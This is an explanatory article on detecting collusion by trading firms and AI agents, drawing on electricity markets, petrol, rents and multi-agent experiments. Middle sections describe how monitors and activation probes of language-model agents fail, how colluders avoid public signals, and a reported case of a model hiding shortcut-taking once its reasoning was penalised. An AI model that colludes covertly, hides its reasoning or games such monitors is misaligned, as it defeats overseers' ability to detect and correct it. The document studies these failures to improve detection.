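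Batteries may still lower prices overall. Vorrath (2026) reports in *Significant shift* that battery capacity has nearly tripled and that this growth, along with more varied ownership of wind and solar farms, is pushing prices down. But more batteries also mean that batteries set the price in more auctions, so any restraint could cost more if the same two providers keep their shares.

### Warnings and replies

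AEMC staff had warned of algorithmic collusion before the period Eschenbaum studied. They saw three unattractive choices: wait for harm, pay for detection that might be prohibitively expensive, or restrict AI and lose its benefits. Companies submitted well over a million bids in October 2021 alone. Checking what information an algorithm uses may not reveal whether it can learn to collude, and the staff doubted regulators could make firms retrain their software as a test.

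The staff advised publishing only the information needed for efficient bidding, and nothing that reveals a competitor's ability to store or generate power. The July 2025 disclosure did reveal something about that ability, but it also seems to have helped owners bid better. In a separate random sample of energy bids, the share of cases in which an owner could have gained more than $1 by changing its bid fell from 21.7% to 8.8%. The same information can therefore make bidding more efficient and bring the bids of one provider's batteries closer together.

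The staff also proposed a working group with the energy regulator and the competition authority. Modo Energy reports that a government review of the market proposed studying the scale of the problem and setting governance standards. Ministers agreed in principle to the review's core recommendations in December 2025, according to WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025).

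Tesla and Fluence do not appear to have responded publicly to Eschenbaum's findings. In an earlier submission to a consultation that discussed AI trading and concentration, Tesla asked officials to see how the regulator's new monitoring worked before changing the rules further.

Kelly made a fuller case against the collusion theory before the study appeared. He argued that owners can impose their own strategies on the software, that their aims differ, and that an owner can profit by breaking away from the group. He also thought software providers had little reason to risk breaking the law for a marginal gain to their customers. Autobidders do let small companies compete without a trading floor, which is the basis for his warning against overregulation.

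Eschenbaum's results weaken some of these arguments. Owners can choose the settings, but according to the study, they can rarely override individual bids in an auction that runs every five minutes. Breaking away could be profitable, but the test found that batteries left that opportunity unused. Kelly's point about differing aims is harder to dismiss, because those aims depend on contracts and other plants that could not be observed in the test.

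### Evidence from petrol and rents

Studies of other markets also link pricing software to higher prices. AEMC staff cite a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad and co-authors on German petrol stations. After stations adopted algorithmic pricing, margins rose by 9% on average and by 29% in postcodes with only two stations. These increases don't show that a shared supplier was responsible, since separate programs could have learned to respond to each other.

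People can produce the same result without algorithms, and a monitor that looked only for software would have missed it in Perth. BP led price increases there that other petrol retailers learned to follow. The staff cite an estimate that this tacit collusion raised margins by up to 57%.

Research on American rental housing is closer to the battery study. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim considered the same two explanations for how landlords using a common pricing algorithm set rents. The software might just help each landlord respond to demand, or it might take competing landlords' profits into account. Eschenbaum reports that they found evidence of the second. Their test relied on a model of how tenants choose apartments, whereas researchers can rerun an electricity auction almost exactly because its rules are published.

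### Agents built on one model

The operator of a trading platform could run this test on agents that share an underlying language model. It would need a register of who runs which model and a log of each agent's offers, its commitments, and the information it had when it made each offer. An operator that keeps these records from the start won't have to guess from company filings who runs which model.

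The operator would also need an environment it can rerun. Eschenbaum could hold every other bid fixed because each auction lasts only five minutes and the bids are already in. If agents negotiate, changing one offer alters everything that follows. Language models also vary from run to run, so the operator would have to run both the original and the changed version many times and compare the averages. But rerunning would also let the rest of the day play out, so the operator wouldn't have to estimate what a saved resource is worth.

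Finally, the operator has to measure what each agent gains or loses. Suppose an agent leaves an hour of shared computing time unused. Using it would let the agent finish three more jobs, but agents on the same model would finish four fewer. If all jobs are equally valuable, the agent's restraint implies that it gives the other agents' jobs at least 0.75 times the weight of its own.

The operator could then give those four jobs to agents on a different model and rerun the day. An agent that still leaves the hour free either yields to all agents or is just bad at claiming resources. If it now takes the hour, the shared model affected its behavior. Eschenbaum could only approximate this comparison with placebo groups, because nobody could swap the software on a rival's battery.

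## Finding signals in public data, records and messages

Firms that want to coordinate need to learn what their rivals intend. In Alberta, Canada, they may have learned this from official market data. Until 2017, the province's system operator published every offer about ten minutes after each hour ended, without the sellers' names. In August 2013, the official monitor, the Market Surveillance Administrator, alleged that large generators were pricing in recognisable patterns. In its view, rivals could tell from the patterns whose offers they were looking at and that those firms would keep their prices high.

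### Names hidden in the cents

Alberta lets a generator offer power at any price up to C$999.99 per MWh, as long as it acts alone. Generators there earned nothing for keeping capacity available, so they had to recover all their costs from power sales. A high offer by itself broke no rule, so the monitor's complaint depended on whether generators had coordinated.

The monitor gave ten days between August 2011 and April 2013 as examples but didn't publish the patterns. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, looked for them and found that TransCanada, one of the five large generators, chose the cents in its prices according to the day of the month. On the first day its prices ended in 6, 15, 24 cents and so on in steps of nine. On the second day they started at 7 cents, and on the eighth day the cycle restarted. About 86% of its offers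 above $100 fitted this pattern. If ATCO, a rival, had assumed that every matching offer above $100 came from TransCanada, it would have been right 87% of the time.

A few cents almost never change which plant runs, so the pattern had no obvious commercial purpose. TransCanada used it in nearly all hours, whatever the demand, so it might have been an internal bookkeeping code. But it began in May 2010, just after the monitor announced that firms could use their own market power, and stopped in August 2013, when the monitor published its allegations. The timing makes bookkeeping less likely, although a company accused of signalling might also drop an innocent habit.

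Capital Power offered power in a ladder of prices exactly $1 apart. For one hour on 19 February 2013, it offered seven blocks at prices from $936 to $942. The day before, it had priced six of the seven blocks below $30. It used such ladders in about a tenth of hours, more often when demand was high. The ladders were a less reliable way to identify the company, because ATCO often placed its own offers within $1 of them. Capital Power kept using them until about July 2014, almost a year after the allegations.

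### Reactions four hours later

Firms could change their prices until two hours before each hour began. The offers for 5 to 6 a.m. came out at about 6:10, so a firm could first respond to them in its offers for 9 to 10 a.m. Brown, Eckert and Lin looked for reactions with exactly this four-hour delay. To isolate late changes, they compared each firm's final offers with the ones it had submitted by noon the day before.

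ATCO moved capacity above or below $100 at short notice in 12.1% of hours on average, and Capital Power did so in 6.2%. If rivals had made a large change of this kind four hours earlier, the chance of such a move rose by 2.5 percentage points for ATCO and 2.2 for Capital Power. Capital Power reacted most strongly to ATCO, which suggests that Capital Power could tell whose offers had changed. TransCanada showed no clear reaction after four hours.

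The evidence that the patterns carried a message is weaker. Neither ATCO nor TransCanada was more likely to change its offers after Capital Power had used its ladder. When TransCanada moved capacity to high prices in those hours, it charged about $30 less than otherwise. It may have been pricing its offers just below Capital Power's, which would fit the monitor's account, or it may have been competing harder. Firms also read and respond to rivals' offers in normal competition, so the separate evidence that Alberta's firms passed up profit points more directly to coordination.

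### A program that learned the patterns

Brown, Eckert and Lin found the patterns by eye and with simple counts, so they may have missed subtler ones. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023), in *Information and Transparency*, used machine learning instead. They worked with the information available to a firm such as ATCO, which saw the offers without names straight away and with names 60 days later. For each month from May to December 2013, they trained a program on three months of older, named offers, then used it to label each new offer as TransCanada's, Capital Power's or another firm's.

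The program was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each applying a series of yes-or-no tests. In May 2013, TransCanada made 22% of the offers that ATCO would have had to label. Its share was 49% among offers of less than 66.5 MW whose prices ended in 6 to 84 cents and had the same ending as another offer in the same hour, and further tests narrowed the search.

Before the monitor's report, the program labelled 86% of offers correctly on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling every offer as coming from the "other" group of firms would have been correct for 63% of offers in May. A more informative measure is how often the program was right when it labelled an offer as TransCanada's. This figure was above 80% in July and below 50% in September.

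By November the program had largely recovered. In *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"*, Nazzini and Henderson put its average accuracy at 82% within three months of the report. Part of the drop had come from the 60-day delay. Until named offers from August became available, the program was searching for a pattern that TransCanada had abandoned. Afterwards it could still use clues such as the size of each block, which often reflects the size of a plant, so removing the names had never made the offers anonymous, even without deliberate patterns.

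### A ruling without a finding of coordination

The monitor wanted to replace the hourly list with totals for broad price bands. Several generators objected, and the case went to the Alberta Utilities Commission. In May 2017, a majority of the commission found that the list had helped firms use market power in some conditions and that firms could use the list for signalling. It also found that the evidence did not show coordination "in any specific instance", but the commission still ended publication, nearly four years after the allegations.

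The commission had heard little about the patterns. The monitor's report for the hearing didn't mention them, and most of the evidence compared actual prices with what they would have been if nobody had changed an offer after first submitting it. Wolak, writing for the system operator, concluded that several firms' offers were consistent with each maximising its own profit, but the same would be true of firms that coordinated on a high-priced equilibrium.

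Alberta's market monitor had every offer, conspicuous patterns in the offers and a plausible account of how those patterns worked, but it didn't prove coordination. It still got the list removed, because the commission could act on the risk of coordination and on the harm from firms acting alone.

Italy fined three generators in 2012 for colluding over voltage support, a service that keeps the grid stable, according to Brown and colleagues' survey of screens. Bids in that market became public after two weeks, and the generators' bids followed those of two weeks earlier. The delay evidently didn't stop them from using the data, perhaps because the grid's need for voltage support changes little over two weeks.

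If firms respond to each other through published data, their reactions should lag by the publication delay, which was four hours in Alberta and two weeks in Italy. A market operator could test this by changing the delay and checking whether the lag changes too.

### What the traders wrote and said

Public data can't show what firms arrange in private. Economists could measure markups in California's electricity market, but company records revealed how some of the trading worked. FERC's staff drew on those records in their *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003).

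In December 2000, lawyers for Enron described the company's schemes in memos, using the traders' own nicknames. In "Fat Boy", Enron overstated how much power its customers would use, which left it with a surplus to sell to the grid operator at the last minute, when the price was higher. To the operator, this looked like a routine forecasting error. In "Death Star", Enron scheduled power around a loop and collected a payment for relieving a congested line, although no extra power had flowed. The operator couldn't see the part of the loop outside its own network.

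Enron could run Fat Boy alone, but other schemes needed a partner. In "Ricochet", Enron bought power in California, sent it to a company outside the state, and bought it back to sell as an import, which could escape the price cap. The outside company earned a fee. FERC's staff also found that Enron had worked with other utilities on some of its schemes. These partnerships were explicit cooperation, but they weren't the joint withholding that economists had looked for in California.

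Telephone recordings came closer to showing coordination between rivals. The staff report discusses calls in which traders at Reliant and BP appeared to coordinate trades to influence the price at Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona. Other transcripts, which FERC released in January 2003, show Reliant's employees planning to shut down plants to raise prices over two days in June 2000. The recordings provided the proof of intent that Joskow and Kahn could not get from output data.

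Messages can provide evidence of coordination only if people discuss their plans in them, and the threat of punishment makes people more careful. In *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen let participants in a laboratory market chat freely. When participants faced possible sanctions, they talked less openly about fixing prices and used more indirect messages.

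Monitors can also search for indirect messages. Duso, Harrington and colleagues used software to look for language associated with collusion in more than 300,000 transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Their method informed the European Commission's surprise inspections of tyre makers in 2024.

### Reading agents' messages and activations

AI agents can leave much fuller records than traders do, because their operator can log every message. The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the log and judges whether the agents are colluding. It could have caught the sellers that agreed on minimum prices in a chat channel. It has much less evidence when the messages look innocent or the agents send none.

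A second kind of monitor, called a probe, reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers record the activations of known colluders and of honest agents, then fit a formula that gives each activation a weight. The weighted sum is the agent's score, and a high score means the agent's activations resemble the colluders'. Probes require access to the activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

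Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes to examine whole groups. They trained the probes on committees of four agents that discussed a case and voted for one of two options. In half the runs, two members had a private channel and instructions to steer the vote toward the worse option.

A monitor then has to turn four scores into one. It can take the highest, or subtract the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3.0, 2.8, 0.2 and 0, the first method gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.8. If all four members are honest but an unusual topic raises each of their scores to 3.0, the first method still gives 3.0, while the second gives zero. The second method works best when there are exactly two colluders, but a real monitor wouldn't know how many there are.

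Rose and colleagues tested the probes on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through ordinary-sounding table talk. They measured how reliably each method ranked colluding groups above honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of the four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the conversations and some examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no method was best on every task, and an operator has to choose one before knowing how its agents might collude.

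A monitor that checks its agents after every round also gets a new chance of a false alarm each time. Rose and colleagues describe a standard way to control this. The monitor starts with an evidence value of 1 and updates it after each round:

new evidence = old evidence × (probability of the latest scores under collusion ÷ their probability under honest conduct)

If the monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 100, an honest group has at most a 1% chance of triggering it, however long the monitor watches. Suppose each round's scores are three times as likely under collusion as under honest play. The evidence then grows to 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243, so the alarm sounds in the fifth round. The 1% limit holds only if the monitor knows how honest agents score. A power market monitor could apply the same formula to hourly offers, but it would first need a good model of competitive offers.

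### Agents that refuse to collude

The near-perfect scores may be weak evidence that probes detect an agent's decision to collude. In the standard tests, researchers give the secret instruction to every colluder and to none of the honest agents, so a probe can do well by detecting only the instruction. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked for this in 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some of their agents received the instruction along with a note saying that they had declined, and then refused to take part. Others used a private channel for honest coordination.

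A probe like Rose and colleagues' scored 0.46 and could not tell colluders from refusers. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal.

| Agents | Share flagged by the rebuilt detector |
|---|---|
| Colluders | 88% |
| Agents that refused to collude | 85% |
| Honest agents coordinating in private | 76% |
| Agents with no special instruction | 19% |

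An operator that acted on these alarms would punish honest coordination almost as often as collusion.

Testing a monitor after the vote can also inflate its score. At that point, a rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scores 0.990, although it uses no other information about the agents. To avoid this, Mohsin and Rahman compared monitors before the vote, when the rule has no votes to check, and included failed attempts at collusion. They set each alarm so that 1% of groups without active collusion would trigger it.

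| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught before the vote |
|---|---|
| Probe from Rose and colleagues | 7% |
| Better of two language models reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
| Probe that also learned from refusers and honest coordinators | 86% |

The 86% probe still mostly detects the instruction. When the researchers deleted the instruction and the private messages from the agents' input, the probe's score for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. An operator that can read its agents' instructions doesn't need a probe to find this instruction, but a similar probe could still help if an outsider had secretly inserted it.

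Mohsin and Rahman trained the 45% probe on agents that received the same instruction and could each decide whether to join. This probe scored 0.73 with the instruction deleted, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. Its worst false alarms were on honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreement on any subject.

A false alarm rate of 1% is also high if collusion is rare. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 honest groups and 10 colluding ones each day. With a 45% detection rate, the probe would catch four or five of the colluding groups and raise about 100 false alarms. It could serve as a screen, but an alarm would be poor evidence against any particular group.

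Monitors that read messages have a different limit. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the group's preferred option in public before the vote. The best reader of public positions that the researchers could build caught 5% of attempts. A better language model might pick up other clues, such as tone, but in most attempts it would still have no public argument to detect.

### Collusion that nobody ordered

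Most of these agents colluded because a researcher told them to. Learning agents that collude tacitly would do so without such an instruction, and the evidence on whether probes can detect tacit collusion is mixed.

Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to favour the colluders' option, so that no prompt had to mention it. Their stronger probe separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995. But at the alarm threshold from the earlier tests, it also flagged 21% of groups in which the same members had been trained on honest coordination. The agents trained to collude had still learned from examples of instructed collusion.

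On another team's recordings of spontaneous collusion, the probe did no better than chance. A simple word-counting program scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their plans openly. Rose and colleagues' probes partly succeeded on other examples of emergent collusion. In one of those settings, only 2 of 229 colluding episodes contained any mention of the coordination, so a monitor reading the messages would have missed nearly all of those episodes.

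An operator that can use both kinds of monitor probably should, because the two fail in different situations. Agents that know about a monitor may still find ways around it.

### When the visible sign disappears

TransCanada's pattern vanished as soon as the monitor complained about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar experience at Google. While training a language model, the company meant to penalise it for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

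Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts, but nobody knows whether Alberta's firms had coordinated at all, or whether they went on doing so after TransCanada changed its prices. In both cases, though, the visible sign became a less reliable guide to conduct once it had consequences. Brown and colleagues similarly warn that if firms learn an agency is screening one source of public information for collusion, they may switch to another.

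Google gives this episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Operators of trading agents could follow the same rule and keep the monitor's findings out of the agents' rewards. They would still need a measure that agents can't improve by keeping quiet, such as how far prices are above the competitive benchmark.

### Closing a channel or watching it

Closing a channel stops every signal sent through it, including those that a monitor watching it would not recognise. Prices in cents give each Alberta offer 100 possible endings, and a firm can submit up to seven offers for each generating unit, so there are an enormous number of possible codes. Rounding prices to whole dollars would have removed TransCanada's pattern at almost no cost to anyone, but it would have left Capital Power's ladder and the telltale block sizes. The monitor's proposal to publish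 only totals for each price band would have removed all three from the published data.

Closing a channel also takes useful information away from honest firms. Supporters of Alberta's list argued that it gave generators information about market conditions, which can change within hours when a plant fails or the wind drops. In a theoretical model by Pär Holmberg and Wolak, firms that act alone charge smaller markups when they have better shared information about costs. The same openness also helps a cartel notice when a member cheats. Australia's 2025 disclosure of battery data seems to have both improved owners' bids and made the timing of batteries with the same provider more similar.

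Regulators have made different choices about disclosure. The European Union required more of it in its electricity markets in 2013. FERC considered new reporting rules for natural gas in 2012, but the US Justice Department warned that they could help firms coordinate, and FERC dropped the idea in 2015.

Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues could test the monitor's claims because Alberta published named offers after 60 days. Publishing names after a long delay keeps such research possible, but it also lets firms check their guesses about who made each offer. An operator could avoid this by giving researchers the names privately.

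Whether an operator should close a channel between AI agents or monitor it depends mainly on whether the agents need it to do their work. Sellers that are supposed to compete have little reason to talk to each other, so an operator loses little by closing a private channel between them. But in the computing budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, teams of agents that shared a task did far better when they could send messages. The operator of such a team would do better to keep the channel, monitor it and accept some false alarms.

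Closing the chat channel won't stop agents from coordinating through prices, as the Q-learning programs did. An operator could show each agent only its own sales and the clearing price, but an agent can still infer from the clearing price that a rival has started competing harder. The operator could prevent this only by delaying the price, which honest agents need to decide what to sell next.

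## Experimenting on the agents themselves

Nobody could rerun California's summer of 2000 with one company bidding differently and the other four free to respond. Economists can recalculate a single auction with changed offers, but they can't observe what rivals would have done in the next one. If software had placed the bids, an investigator could have copied every program, made one compete harder and watched how the others responded. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) reports this kind of experiment in a simulated power market.

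### Four generators on a small network

The market has seven connected locations and four competing generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW. Depending on the setting, consumers need 66, 85 or 96 MW, whatever the price. Two generators always cost €20 per MWh to run. The other two also cost €20 when all costs are equal, €30 and €10 when costs differ moderately, and €40 and €1 when they differ a lot.

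The researchers combined three demand levels with three cost patterns and ran each combination with and without limits on what the power lines could carry, which gave 18 settings. No generator is pivotal without line limits, because the other three can always supply at least 115 MW, but with limits a generator may be indispensable to its own part of the network.

A learning program bids for each generator by choosing one number, the slope:

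offer price = marginal cost + slope × position within the generator's capacity (from 0 to 1)

With a slope of zero, the generator offers all its output at cost. With a cost of €20 and a slope of €120, it offers the first of its 12 blocks at €25 and the last at €135. After each auction, the program receives its own output, its profit and the price at every location, but not its rivals' offers.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the programs for 100,000 auctions in each setting. The programs bid at random in the first 4,000, then experimented less and less. The researchers measured the results over the last 10,000. Markups were generally modest without line limits and much higher with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

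The researchers then looked for settings where prices had settled, bids were not at their maximum, and a generator could still gain if it alone changed its bid. They chose three, all with line limits: low demand with large cost differences, low demand with moderate cost differences, and medium demand with large cost differences.

### Forcing one generator to compete

In the first test, the researchers took control of one generator. In each auction they gave it the offer that would earn the most if its rivals repeated their latest bids. The other three programs kept bidding for their own generators. If they were colluding, they should cut their bids to punish the defector, then return to the old prices.

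With low demand and large cost differences, all three rivals did this, which reduced the defector's profit until they eased off. With low demand and moderate cost differences, two rivals reacted strongly enough to make defection costly, while the third hardly reacted. With medium demand, the rivals showed no comparable reaction and the defector kept its gain.

The researchers judged these patterns from the shape of the graphs. Unlike Tran and Yu, they didn't compare the rivals' cuts with those that would maximise current profit, so some of the apparent punishment could be an ordinary response to tougher competition.

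### Removing memory and foresight

For the second test, the researchers retrained the programs with very little memory of past auctions and very little weight on future profit. Training under these conditions gives a program almost no incentive to sacrifice profit today to punish a rival. If collusion alone had been keeping prices high, bids should have fallen towards cost.

The bids didn't fall reliably. The changes differed in size and direction between generators, and in the medium-demand setting bids stayed close to their earlier levels. The line limits still gave generators power over the price, so part of the markup came from ordinary market power.

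When the researchers repeated the forced defection with the retrained programs, the punishment disappeared in both low-demand settings. They take this as support for collusion, but a program that can't remember the last auction can't react to it for any reason, competitive or collusive. Removing only the foresight would be more informative, because a program that still cut its bids would be following its immediate interest.

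The result also complicates any remedy, because an authority could prove that the programs punish each other, stop them from doing so, and find that buyers pay almost as much as before.

### Letting the generators respond in turn

The third test starts from the learned bids. The generators then take turns, each switching to its own most profitable offer. Colluding generators should gain at first and then lose as competition spreads.

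In both low-demand settings, profits rose at first but then generally fell below their previous level. The pattern was clearest with moderate cost differences, where all four generators ended up worse off. It did not appear in the medium-demand setting.

| Setting | Rivals punish and forgive | Punishment ends without memory and foresight | Early gains turn into losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
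| Low demand, moderate cost differences | Yes, two of three rivals | Yes | Yes |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | No punishment to remove | No |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the two low-demand settings are consistent with tacit collusion, but they attribute the high prices in the medium-demand setting to the generators' positions on the network. A monitor that looked only at markups would have had reason to suspect collusion in all three settings.

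### How far these results reach

During training, each program learned with a critic, a second neural network that estimates how profitable a bid will be. The critics could use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally give each other. The programs bid without the critics and never exchanged messages, but companies that train their software separately might find it harder to reach the same result.

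Demand, costs and line limits also stayed fixed within each setting, so any change in price came from a change in a bid. In a real market, the price may fall because the wind picks up, which would make it harder for a program to detect a defection.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested only three of 18 settings and chose them because they looked suspicious, so two positive results out of three don't show how common collusion would be. Repeating the training led to different outcomes in Tran and Yu's experiments, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou don't report whether it did in theirs. They describe their results as a warning that calls for more research.

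### When a group gains at its team's expense

Agents on a team are supposed to share an objective, so an auditor can measure collusion by what a subgroup gains while the team loses. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with language-model agents that divide up software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments. A known formula gives the team's score and each agent's part of it.

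The formula allows the researchers to calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it would have scored with its best alternative choice if everyone else had chosen the same. They then compare the suspected group with the rest:

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the group

Suppose two suspected agents could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently, and the other four could each have gained 3. The pair's advantage is 2 points, because each of the two came 2 points closer to its best available result than the others did.

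In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. A language model also scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change after adding a private channel | No instruction to collude | Instruction to maximise the pair's joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
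| Models whose message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If it had none, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues' own statistical test supports this reading. Without the instruction, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, which includes zero. The message score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71.

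The private channel therefore changed what agents wrote more reliably than what they did. The researchers call plans that agents don't carry out "collusion on paper". They did find a significant rise in coalition advantage when they ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times, but they had picked that model because its first results looked collusive. A private channel also gives two agents more room to communicate, so some of the effect may not come from secrecy. Giving the pair an extra public channel would help separate the two explanations.

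The hospital task shows why an auditor needs to look at groups as well as the team's total score. Nakamura and colleagues told some groups to favour themselves without lowering that score. Groups that included the agent in charge of shared supplies mostly succeeded. The team still performed about as well as an honest one, so a monitor watching only the total score would have missed these groups.

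Coalition advantage can expose such a group, but the researchers knew which agents to compare because they had chosen them. Six agents form 15 possible pairs, while 16 agents form 120 pairs and more than 65,000 groups of two or more. An auditor that tested every group would find many that looked suspicious by chance. A register of who operates each agent and which model it uses would narrow the search.

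### Auditing pricing agents from their records

In a market, nobody has a formula for what an agent would have earned at a different price. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose estimating those earnings from decisions the agent logged while in use.

For each price the agent charged, the auditor calculates how much more the agent would have earned by charging one other price in all the rounds where it charged that one, with rivals' prices unchanged. The agent's calibrated regret is the sum of the largest gains for each price, divided by the total number of rounds. In the market where products cost $1 to make, a firm that always charges $1.80 against a rival at $1.80 could earn $3.68 more per round by charging $1.60, so its regret is at least $3.68. If both firms charge the Nash price of $1.47, their regret is zero.

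This calculation leaves out how rivals would react later. An agent that keeps its price high to avoid punishment therefore has high regret, and so does an agent that never learned to undercut.

The estimate is possible only if the agent varies its prices at random and the log records each price, the resulting sales and the probability of every price the agent might have charged. If an agent charges $1.60 in a random tenth of rounds, the auditor multiplies the sales from those rounds by ten to estimate how much the agent would have sold at $1.60 in every round.

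The original audit required the agent to have some chance of charging each price in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) removed this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For a price the agent had no chance of charging, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the evidence allows, which are the sales at the next lower price the agent might have charged. The agent passes if its regret is low even on this assumption.

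Examining each price separately can reveal gains that a weaker measure, external regret, misses. External regret compares the agent's profit only with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that charges $0.30 to buyers it knows have little to spend and $0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. No single price would earn more, so the seller passes the weaker test. But it would earn more by charging $0.60 whenever it now charges $0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that programs with low external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices, although two common programs of this type settled on competitive prices in simulations.

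The audit may need a lot of data. Suppose an agent has ten possible prices up to $1, gives each price it might charge at least a 5% chance, and is allowed regret of 1 cent per round. The formula in the 2025 paper then requires about 7.3 billion rounds for 95% confidence, or roughly 70,000 years of five-minute auctions. That many rounds would be enough even in the worst case, and Hartline and colleagues got informative results from simulations of one million rounds. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) has a similar formula, and in both, halving the permitted regret quadruples the number of rounds.

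### What passing the audit leaves open

An agent that passes the audit has priced roughly in its own immediate interest, for at least one cost that the auditor considers plausible. Hartline and colleagues call this "plausible non-collusion". The result applies only to the period in the log and depends heavily on which costs the auditor considers plausible.

The problem appeared in a test with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were $0.10 and $0.20. The sellers usually settled on prices of $0.60 and $0.65, compared with $0.50 and $0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. At the first seller's true cost of $0.10, its estimated regret was about $0.012 per round. If the auditor accepted that the cost might be $0.30, estimated regret fell to about $0.003, low enough to pass a limit of $0.006. An auditor still needs good cost data, as power market monitors do.

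Failing the audit doesn't prove collusion either, because an agent that is bad at setting prices will also fail. Hartline and colleagues think a regulator could reasonably prohibit such agents anyway, since programs that meet the standard already exist.

An audit of one agent at a time can also miss harm that depends on how several agents' bids move together. Suppose two buyers bid for an item that sells at the higher bid, and each bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 and $100. If the bids are independent, the average price is $93.33. If the two buyers always bid the same amount, it is $90. The seller loses an average of $3.33, but each buyer's bids, viewed alone, have the same distribution in both cases.

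*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that no test of a single bidder's history can detect this conduct if the shared part of the bids is random from one auction to the next. Its simulations suggest that a regret audit wouldn't distinguish it from honest bidding either, if honest bids also vary for reasons the auditor can't explain.

The study tested for the effect in 20 language models, each under three prompts. After the researchers adjusted for the features of each order, bids from two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with almost zero for different models. This correlation is weak, but it does not require the copies to exchange messages.

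Comparing agents' logs with each other can raise false alarms, because honest bidders often move together too. Xu and colleagues studied auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. To keep false alarms at 5%, a monitor there would have to ignore correlations below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81. They suggest counting how many independent decision-makers a market really has, which is easier than proving a conspiracy.

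### Retraining a program to see whether it defects

Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, proposed a test that doesn't require cost or demand estimates. The tester freezes one program's strategy and makes its rival relearn from scratch. If the two were colluding, the retrained program should find a way to exploit the frozen one. This happened in his simulations, and the retrained program found no better strategy when the frozen program always charged the Nash price.

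Courthoud also found collusion that would confuse a monitor looking only for punishment by rivals. He gave each program its own past prices but not its competitor's. When one program was forced to cut its price, its competitor did not react, but the program itself cut further and lost profit before returning to the high price. It had learned a pricing pattern that punished its own price cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable. An auditor who forces a price cut should therefore let the program choose its next price and track its profit as well as its rival's reaction.

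Courthoud himself raised the main objection, that firms can't reasonably be asked to reset a working program. Relearning takes time and loses money, and every rival would have to stop learning during the test. AEMC staff cite his objection when explaining their own doubts about retraining.

He addressed this by retraining the program on its own recent records. These include the market's responses to unusual prices the program tried while it was still experimenting, which the tester can use in place of the rivals. As before, programs that had been colluding chose more competitive prices after retraining. But the results were noisier, and in the standard market the retrained programs' profits were not significantly higher.

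An auditor with a copy of the software can avoid part of the objection by retraining the copy while the original keeps running. The auditor must still pay for the computing and still needs the rivals' programs, or records that can stand in for them.

### Whether a copy behaves like the original

Programs that collude with the rivals they trained against often stop when matched with different ones. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that collusion consistently broke down in new settings and did not recover with further learning. An auditor who tests a copy of an agent against standard opponents could therefore clear an agent that colludes with its real competitors. Testing copies of the whole group together would avoid this mistake.

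*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes an audit that requires only querying the firms' pricing programs. For every pair of prices the two firms might have charged last, the auditor records what the programs would charge next. Competing programs tend to move straight to the same low prices, while colluding programs often go through a punishment first, so many paths pass through one bottleneck before prices recover.

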